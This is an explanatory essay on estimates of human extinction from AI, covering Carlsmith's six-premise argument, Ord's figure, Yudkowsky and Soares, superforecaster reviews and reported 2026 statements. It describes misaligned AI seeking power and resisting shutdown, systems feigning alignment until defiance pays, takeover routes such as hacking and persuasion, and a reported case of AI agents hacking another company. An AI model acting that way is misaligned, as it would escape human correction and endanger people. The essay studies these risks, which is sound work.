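# Human-Level AI Timelines and the Probability of Human Extinction This Century

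## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do what humans can do across the board, from scientific research to persuasion. Many researchers argue that its arrival could lead to human extinction, the death of all humans. Their argument does not require extinction to be likely. It has four premises:

1. Human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving this century.
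2. If it arrives, there is some chance that it leads to human extinction.
3. Together these make a probability of extinction this century that is not trivial.
4. A probability of that size justifies concern, and effort to bring it down.

The third premise comes from the first two by multiplication:

P(extinction) = P(human-level AI) × P(extinction | human-level AI)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 5% chance if it does, gets a 4% overall risk of extinction. Someone else can get the same 4% from a 20% chance of arrival and a 20% risk, so two people can agree on the overall figure while disagreeing about both inputs. The formula leaves out extinction caused by AI below human level. It also applies a single risk figure to every arrival date, although an arrival in 2090 would leave only ten years for extinction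 to occur this century.

No forecast can settle the fourth premise, because it concerns what people ought to do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a modest version of it, that a risk with a very high impact merits discussion even among people who think the event very improbable. Discussion takes few resources, but a case for large spending, or for halting a technology, needs a stronger premise and probably a higher estimate of the chance of extinction.

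### Origins

The argument starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), an article by the British statistician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. The article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. It raises the danger only in a proviso, where Good says the machine would be the last invention people need ever make if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological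 Singularity* (1993) and objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), later restated Good's reasoning as a philosophical argument with explicit premises. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in *Intelligence explosion* (2012), defended three claims that come close to the modern version of the argument: human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, vastly superhuman AI has a good chance of following it, and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit them enormously.

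The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book "Superintelligence" (2014) brought the argument to many readers. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, Bostrom reasons that humans are made of useful matter and depend on many more local resources, all of which a machine could use for other purposes. He concludes that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

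On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did AI scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

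The number came to wide notice later. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, a senior colleague there put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade, and newspapers took up the figure, among them the L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

### Why the human level, and why soon after it

The human level matters to the argument mainly because machines that reach it could do AI research, and progress in AI would then no longer depend on how many capable people a company can hire. Acting without supervision matters too, because a system that only answers questions can make its users powerful but does not carry out plans of its own. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) therefore limited his six-premise version of the argument to systems that also make and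 carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and whose models of the world represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over humans.

Neither property requires a machine to match people at everything. Carlsmith required only that a system outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy similarly suggested that a forecaster worried about loss of control might ignore most occupations and ask when machines will equal a 90th-percentile worker in AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that a system could be dangerous once it surpasses people in enough fields, even if it doesn't surpass them in all. The date when AI matches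 people at everything is therefore only a rough guide to when it becomes dangerous, which could quite possibly happen earlier. Forecasters still usually use that date, partly because surveys and forecasting sites ask about it.

Most versions of the argument place the danger in the months or years after the milestone, because of the feedback loop that Good described. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki, gives a current account of this loop. If AI systems reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. These systems would build better and cheaper successors, and the workforce would grow again.

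Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. This measures whether research labour grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress slows if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, from historical data on three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

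Much depends on those two conditions. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and limited data suggest that no explosion of this kind can happen if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that point mixed. Training runs can also take three months or more at present. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided about recursive improvement.

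On this account, speed is dangerous because it leaves less time to build safeguards just as people drop out of the research process and lose the chance to notice faults. But the argument can hold without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith put less weight on rapid self-improvement than earlier writers and noted that his main arguments do not require the relevant systems to arrive in any particular period.

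### How AI could cause extinction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sorts the proposed routes to extinction into two groups: accidents and misuse, and AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Three terms recur in the literature on both groups.

Misalignment means that a system pursues objectives its builders did not intend. Almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a capable misaligned system would have a reason to gain power and resist shutdown.

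Misuse means that people direct the harm, for example by using AI to create a highly lethal pathogen.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. Haste or competition between developers could lead to this, but misalignment is what would make it deadly.

### What the probabilities mean

These probabilities are credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. They are not observed frequencies, because no one has a record of past worlds in which human-level AI arrived. A person with a credence of 5% in extinction thinks it is as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of twenty. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), held that the relevant probability is roughly the credence an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence now available. In his example, a cave that may be home to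 a hungry lion is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether it is, even if no lion lives there.

Conditional risk is the probability of extinction given that human-level AI arrives, or arrives by a stated date. If a person estimates a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2100 and a 5% overall chance that it arrives by then and causes extinction, their conditional risk is 10%. Confusing the overall risk with the conditional risk would double or halve this person's estimate.

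The choice of summary statistic can affect a reported estimate more than the choice of group. If five people give estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%, the median, or middle value, is 5%, but the mean is 20% because the one high answer pulls it up. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some level of AI arrives. Writers usually give its median, the year by which the person thinks arrival is as likely as not. A median of 2060 is compatible with a 10% chance of arrival by 2030. The mean is of little use for timelines because it is not finite if the person allows any chance that the technology never arrives.

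The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a probability of 9.6% over ten years and about 52% from 2027 through 2100. Few people in this debate believe the hazard is constant. On the usual account, it is close to zero until very capable systems exist, rises steeply around their arrival, and falls again if people learn to control them. An estimate of 10% within a decade therefore can't be extended to the whole century by assuming the same yearly rate.

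### Four outcomes that go by similar names

People often call their estimates p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the meaning of "doom" varies between speakers, and generally includes extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. These differences in meaning are large enough to change the estimate.

Extinction is the death of all humans, although some forecasting questions also count a fall in the population to below 5,000. Forecasting panels define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, which today would be over 800 million. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, which could happen without any deaths.

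Existential catastrophe is broader than the other terms in that it covers both extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's classification includes a civilisation that survives but stagnates forever, and one that matures in a permanently flawed form. The philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition should count extinction only if it comes too early, because the eventual heat death of the universe makes extinction inevitable. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which might include machines that outlived their makers. Read literally, his definition would then make the death of every human an existential catastrophe only if what the machines went on to do was worth little.

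The same person can consistently hold a different credence for each outcome, say 12% for a global catastrophe, 10% for an existential catastrophe, 8% for disempowerment and 3% for extinction. The only firm constraint is that premature extinction cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe, which includes it. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates also differ by outcome. He treated disempowerment as one premise and its being an existential catastrophe as another, and estimated about 5% for the whole chain by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, multiplied his probabilities for the first four premises, which end with AI systems seeking power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage, and got about 14%. The AI experts in that institute's 2022 tournament gave 12% for a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 3% for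 extinction.

News reports rarely distinguish between such outcomes. In September 2026, NDTV reported Hinton's 10% for extinction alongside another 10%, from a survey of more than 270 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The experts' figure was for "catastrophic harm", meaning at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if developers add no further safeguards. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the survey's threshold of a million.

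### Where the four positions part

People who see a moderate chance of extinction this century, from a few percent to some tens of percent, accept all four premises. Those who think extinction is likely object that "some chance" in the second premise is far too mild. The best known of them is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is listed as above 95% in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Those who think extinction is very unlikely mostly accept that human-level AI is coming but dispute the second premise. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from it. Critics who think all these probabilities are too weak to guide policy dispute the third premise, because they see the probabilities as the product of two guesses with no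 past cases or standard method behind them.

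## The case for a moderate chance of extinction this century

People who put the risk between 1% and 30% usually reason that several things would have to go wrong before AI could end humanity, and that none of these is certain, but none is so unlikely that the danger is negligible. The most detailed version of this reasoning is Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith first argues that a misaligned AI system, unlike other dangerous technologies, might resist people's efforts to correct it. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it. He gives less weight to the popular comparison between AI's power over humans and humans' power over chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will shape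 the machines they build.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument covers the period to 2070 and concerns the capable, planning systems described earlier, which Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true.

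| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the rows above hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
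| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility is a personal forecast, and he devoted little of the report to defending it. He relied on other research at Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as a benchmark and extrapolates trends in machine learning. Her model put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower than 65%, but thought anything under 10% was "weirdly confident".

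He put the chance of strong incentives to build systems that can plan and understand the wider world at 80%, because these abilities would help with many of the tasks that people want to automate. Training might also produce both abilities even if nobody intended it. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

The 40% for the difficulty of alignment depends on a distinction between full and practical alignment. A fully aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation, while a practically aligned one only has to avoid doing so in the situations it meets, and its builders can help by limiting its abilities or surroundings. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult, because developers select systems for their measured behaviour and do not directly control or understand the objectives inside them. He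 was much less sure that practical alignment would be very difficult, because training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of it, and a system that only pretends to be aligned would need objectives that extend beyond its release and would have to get through testing undetected.

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance to a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He reasoned that if the earlier premises hold, people would have tempting but unsafe systems, and the least careful developers would put pressure on the rest. He doubted that countries would coordinate well, citing climate change as an example. But he also expected smaller failures to give warning first, and companies and governments to have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes.

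Going from that level of damage to disempowering nearly everyone is a large step, and he gave it a 40% chance. A system might hack computers, steal or earn money, hire people, spread persuasive falsehoods or threaten violence. These methods have limits, because new chip factories cost billions of dollars, large projects are hard to hide, and a system that outperforms any individual still faces organised groups with AI of their own. People have also held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, after its accidents, nuclear power. But these defences could fail if progress is very fast, if safe systems are less competitive than unsafe ones, or if misaligned systems behave well for years until open defiance is worth the risk.

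Carlsmith said he had thought least about the last figure, 95%. It would be lower for someone who believes that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share good values. He doubted this, and pointed out that a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

### What the 5% covers and how the timeline enters it

Carlsmith's 5% includes futures in which people survive, because he counted peaceful ways for AI systems to disempower humanity, such as supplying valuable goods and services. But it leaves out people misusing AI, as well as the last thirty years of the century. Carlsmith would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. The chance of extinction this century could therefore be higher or lower than 5%.

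The timeline affects the estimate only through the first premise. Raising that premise from 65% to 95%, while holding the others fixed, increases the product from 5.1% to about 7.5%. Raising it to 100% gives 7.9%, which is the risk on his 2021 figures if the first premise is true. However, an earlier arrival might also change the later premises, since it would leave less time to solve alignment.

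In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, in a note that gives only the new total. If that total is still a product of the same six premises, a shorter timeline can't explain the whole increase, because even a 100% chance that the AI arrives in time would give less than 8%. In that case at least one of the later probabilities must have risen, most likely the 40% for disempowerment. Carlsmith told a reviewer that he was thinking of revising that figure, because he had underestimated the chance that AI goes on to take control in a world where it has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Doubling that figure to 80% would bring the product to 10.3%.

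Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he assigned low and then high probabilities to every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also had more general doubts, because detailed stories about the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

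### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

The best-known criticism of the method is that splitting a claim into many steps makes it look improbable. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote a book with him arguing that extinction is the likely outcome, applied it to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Cautious people who are unsure about a step tend to give it a probability near 50%, so their answer for n steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% falls between them.

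Soares's example of the fallacy was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and estimated his chance of winning it at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Whatever carried him through the early stages also made him more likely to get through the later ones. Soares thinks the same holds for AI. In his view, if the first two steps on someone's list happen, the thinking behind the list was probably sound, and the remaining steps should get probabilities close to 100%.

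Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. An appendix to the report reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he admitted, he wrote the short version after becoming used to the long one. He also restated the argument as a list of ways for humanity to be fine, and got a 95% chance that it would be. Soares replied that this version has the same bias, because disaster still requires every one of several things to go wrong.

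Soares reversed the chain by listing conditions for survival instead of catastrophe. In his version, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival, though these numbers are illustrative and not Soares's own estimates. Carlsmith replied that survival may not need all three conditions, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem and people might cope with less time to prepare.

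His more general answer was that some claims do require many things to happen, and multiplying is the right way to estimate their probability. An example is the chance that a person wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The steps need to be ones that people can be uncertain about separately. For AI, he thought that at least three qualify: the systems arrive, alignment turns out to be hard, and people fail to deal with it. How hard alignment is, for instance, has no obvious connection with how soon the systems arrive. In an online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that failing to break a claim into steps can hide how many conditions it contains.

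The method seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares got 77% with Carlsmith's three-premise version and 69% with the six-premise version. Doubling the number of premises therefore lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, while the gap between him and Carlsmith was more than seventy. Most of that gap comes from disagreements about the world, above all about whether there will be warnings and how people will respond to them. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very probably be able to kill everyone, so a disaster of intermediate size is unlikely. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they wasted the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters.

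Carlsmith predicts early failures that prompt corrections, and events in 2026 fit that prediction a little. According to the L.A. Times, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company that summer to solve a problem, and OpenAI then promised closer monitoring and temporarily paused training of a powerful model. But the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and a temporary pause at one company is weak evidence about how the world would respond to something much worse.

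Other critics thought the report's framing lowers estimates even when the arithmetic is correct. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that the report asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when it should ask how the world could make catastrophe extremely unlikely. Surviving one dangerous system does not achieve that if many other developers can build another. Lifland's own estimate was 30%. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% estimate means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the commenter far too confident.

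### Whether the steps are too high

Critics who think Carlsmith's estimate is too high accept the structure of his argument but dispute his probabilities. The best evidence for their view comes from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them to review the report and estimate each premise, and Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their final estimates, from May 2023, were higher than his for the first three premises, at 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives and 58% for the difficulty of alignment. They were far lower for the rest, at 25% for a trillion dollars of damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for the disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%.

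The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about building such systems but much less worried about what would follow. They expected AI to arrive and be hard to align, but they also expected people to contain it.

The same exercise also roughly tests the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying the group's six figures gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% it gave when asked about the whole claim. This is the bias Soares described, although some of the gap probably has another source, since the product of group medians need not equal the median of the members' individual products. Wording also mattered, as the group gave only a 40% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half its figure for APS systems. If AGI did arrive by then, the group gave a 6% chance to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200.

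Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the group. Its written arguments did not persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He also thought the last premise was largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill matters less. Even so, he said that the exercise, and the lack of any sign in financial markets that investors expect explosive growth from AI, had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

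The specialists who reviewed the report disagreed with one another far more than he disagreed with the superforecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected human-level AI by about 2030, gave 65% overall. Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4%, mainly because he thought it plausible that developers could simply select systems that do not seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad gave about 0.00002%, with 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for disempowerment.

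Thorstad's main doubt is whether systems with almost any objective would seek power. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim mathematically. *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such proofs and shows how they arise in two models, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). If Thorstad is right, the theorems do not establish that advanced systems would try to disempower people. The premise would lose one source of support but could still be true, and Carlsmith's case for it rests mostly on informal reasoning about what planners need.

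Critics also object that the steps are not independent, but Carlsmith's method does not require independence, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. It is difficult, however, to properly imagine a world in which those premises hold. Soares thinks that failing to do so makes the later estimates too low, but it could also make them too high. For example, if alignment is visibly hard, developers and governments might become more careful, which would lower the chance of a disaster after deployment.

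### Toby Ord's 1 in 10

The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar figure with a shorter argument. In "The Precipice" (2020), he estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years and a 1 in 6 chance from all causes, so AI accounts for more than half of the total. Like Carlsmith's, these figures are for existential catastrophe, so his estimate for extinction alone would be lower.

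Ord started from what he took to be the general view among AI researchers, that AI has about a 50% chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. He then argued that no one should be shocked if such systems ended up in control of the future, given how hard it looks to align them with human values. His overall risk estimate of about 10% implies a conditional risk of about 20% if such systems are developed, more than twice the 7.9% in Carlsmith's 2021 report. Ord's estimates already allow for serious efforts to reduce the danger, and he said they could easily be three times too high or too low.

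Ord's version has too few steps for the multiple-stage fallacy to matter much. But the 20% covers nearly everything in dispute, so a reader who doubts it cannot tell which part to question. In a 2024 talk, "The Precipice Revisited", Ord described some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. Language models trained on human writing had replaced the game-playing agents he had in mind when he wrote the book, which he saw as partly good news. Competition between developers had become more intense, but governments had started to take the risk seriously.

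### The statements of September 2026

Some people inside AI companies now give estimates as high as Ord's for a period a tenth as long. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. In the post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

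That sentence gives no probability, and it reports what other people believe. Coxon argued that the companies are racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the resulting systems could "hack anything" and acquire real power. He added that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The L.A. Times noted that cynics suspect the large AI companies of advertising the danger to attract rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That motive is less plausible for someone who has just left one of those companies and accused it of acting irresponsibly.

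The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He agreed in a public reply to Coxon that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." International Business Times also reported that he considers today's chatbots a low extinction risk but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. He said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. He wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning such a system and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

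His decade runs to September 2036. The L.A. Times article has the correct wording, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade", which cuts the period to about four years.

A short timeline alone is not enough to reach Hubinger's estimate. If the premises about feasibility and incentives are certain and the other four keep the probabilities Carlsmith gave them in 2021, the chance of disempowerment by 2070 is 9.9%. Anyone who expects a greater than 10% chance of everyone dying by 2036, by the same route, must also think that alignment is harder, or failures harder to contain, than Carlsmith did. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan supports the view that alignment is harder. His published comments don't break his estimate into steps, so readers can't check each step as they can with Carlsmith's.

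Geoffrey Hinton was more guarded. He told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, as International Business Times reported, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He reasoned that people have never made anything more intelligent than themselves, and that such a system could design lethal viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks or cause chaos just by talking to people. He has said on CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making "a wild guess". He was endorsing a figure already in the news, so his comment adds a respected supporter for it but not a separate estimate.

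Paul Christiano wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will lose control of AI in a "catastrophic and irreversible" way, and "in the very near term". He gave no number, and his time span is the shortest of the four but also the vaguest. Losing control of AI would also not necessarily kill everyone.

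## The case that extinction is the likely outcome

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built by any company or country with anything like present methods will kill every human. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Soares is its president. MIRI began in 2000, under another name, with the goal of building a superintelligence, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025), her critical review of the book. Yudkowsky soon became more worried about the risks and changed the institute's purpose.

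### From training to extinction

Engineers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can work out the system's aims by reading those numbers. The book describes such AIs as "grown, not crafted". MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that these systems violate many of the assumptions people usually make about machines.

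Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour while a system is weak and under observation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system trained for general competence to develop its own goals as a side effect, and these goals not to match what its makers wanted. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Humans still like sweet things, but they have invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

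An AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown, so even a goal that isn't hostile could be fatal. Keeping people alive and flourishing would rarely be the most efficient way to reach that goal. In a passage that Collier quotes, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a superintelligence would no more happen to keep people flourishing than people happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. The book also rejects the idea that it would keep people as workers, trading partners or pets. A separate chapter argues that humanity would lose to a rogue superintelligence, and three more give a fictional account of how one might take over. People who think extinction very unlikely dispute that humanity would lose.

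The last step in the argument is that people get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because a failure would leave no one alive to investigate it. According to MIRI's *A Closer Look at Before and After*, people have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment has to hold after it becomes that powerful. Engineers in other fields can learn from disasters. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA found the probable causes and went on to land six crews on the Moon.

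### Why they avoid percentages and dates

Yudkowsky and Soares do not multiply a list of uncertain premises, a method that Soares thinks biases estimates downwards. Their claim is conditional, and it turns the overall risk into something close to this:

P(extinction) ≈ P(someone builds superintelligence with present methods) × nearly 1

A person who puts the first factor at 70% and the second near 100% gets a risk of almost 70%. If a treaty cut the first factor to 10%, the risk would fall to about 10% without any progress in alignment. An overall percentage therefore combines a claim about how AI works with a guess about what governments will do.

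*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky asks for estimates that depend on what people do. He adds that two people with the same number may have very different pictures of the problem, and that most people lack the training in prediction to give a meaningful number. In his view, p(doom) has become something like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

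Yudkowsky has given numbers himself, however. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times profile, a reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. As an overall forecast, that would require both factors in the formula to be at least 99.5%, which leaves almost no hope for the treaty he campaigns for. It makes more sense as a forecast of what will happen if nobody stops the race.

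One commenter on the thread thought it would be crazy to discuss an AI takeover without ever estimating its probability, especially for someone with such confident opinions. Another noted that developers will build superintelligence with the methods available at the time, so an estimate based on present methods could greatly overstate the risk. The forecaster Peter Wildeford's summary of the book extends the claim to "current or foreseeable methods". This partly answers the second comment but makes the claim harder to defend, because it now covers techniques nobody has tried.

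*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the arrival date of superhuman AI as much harder to predict than the outcome. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's one "easy call" about the future of AI is that building superhuman AI will, by default, lead to a loss of control over it. The publisher's description puts the arrival of superintelligence only within "years or decades". Yudkowsky says he spent twenty years telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties. He has reason to be wary of dates, since he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls that prediction but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

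According to this argument, the date superintelligence arrives determines how long people have to prevent it, but does not affect what happens if they fail. Arrival in 2060 would be as deadly as arrival in 2030 if methods had not improved in between. But they might well improve in those thirty years, so the date could matter more than the argument implies.

### A worldwide halt

If any superintelligence would kill everyone, it would not help much if only one careful company or country stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that halts the development of more powerful AI everywhere, and MIRI has published a draft. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost about $240,000, at roughly $30,000 each, so the limit would affect few private individuals. The largest training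 runs, however, use tens of thousands of chips. People could keep today's chatbots, and work on medical AI could continue under supervision. In a 2023 article for Time, quoted by International Business Times, Yudkowsky wrote that countries breaking the limits should face air strikes on their data centres.

The halt is meant to buy time. DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that Soares regards alignment as an engineering problem that people can solve but may not solve soon enough. The authors think a treaty is possible because the leaders of every country would want to survive, as they did during the Cold War. They recommend that governments that are not yet convinced at least prepare the means to stop later. Some politicians have made similar demands. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as Common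 Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that a ban is extremely unlikely and could backfire, for instance by stopping the leading companies while others catch up. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, he wrote that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1% and 40%, and that he favours many smaller measures, including some that would slow an intelligence explosion. He worries that talk of certain doom makes people give up. He once tried to interest a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but the donor took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI and dismissed it.

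Bensinger came to think that he and MacAskill agreed on most of what matters for policy, including extensive monitoring of computing power and the possible need for a slowdown. He thought this agreement mattered far more than whether the risk is 20–50% or higher. The book's policy therefore depends less on its confidence, since someone who puts the risk at 30% could support the same treaty. That person would also find it harder to dismiss every lesser measure as useless.

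### Whether gradual progress gives people more than one try

Collier is worried about superintelligence too, but she thinks the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability, an assumption that gets little defense. AI has improved quickly, but along fairly predictable curves. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. If progress stays continuous, she argues, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right, because work on existing systems will still be useful for the next ones.

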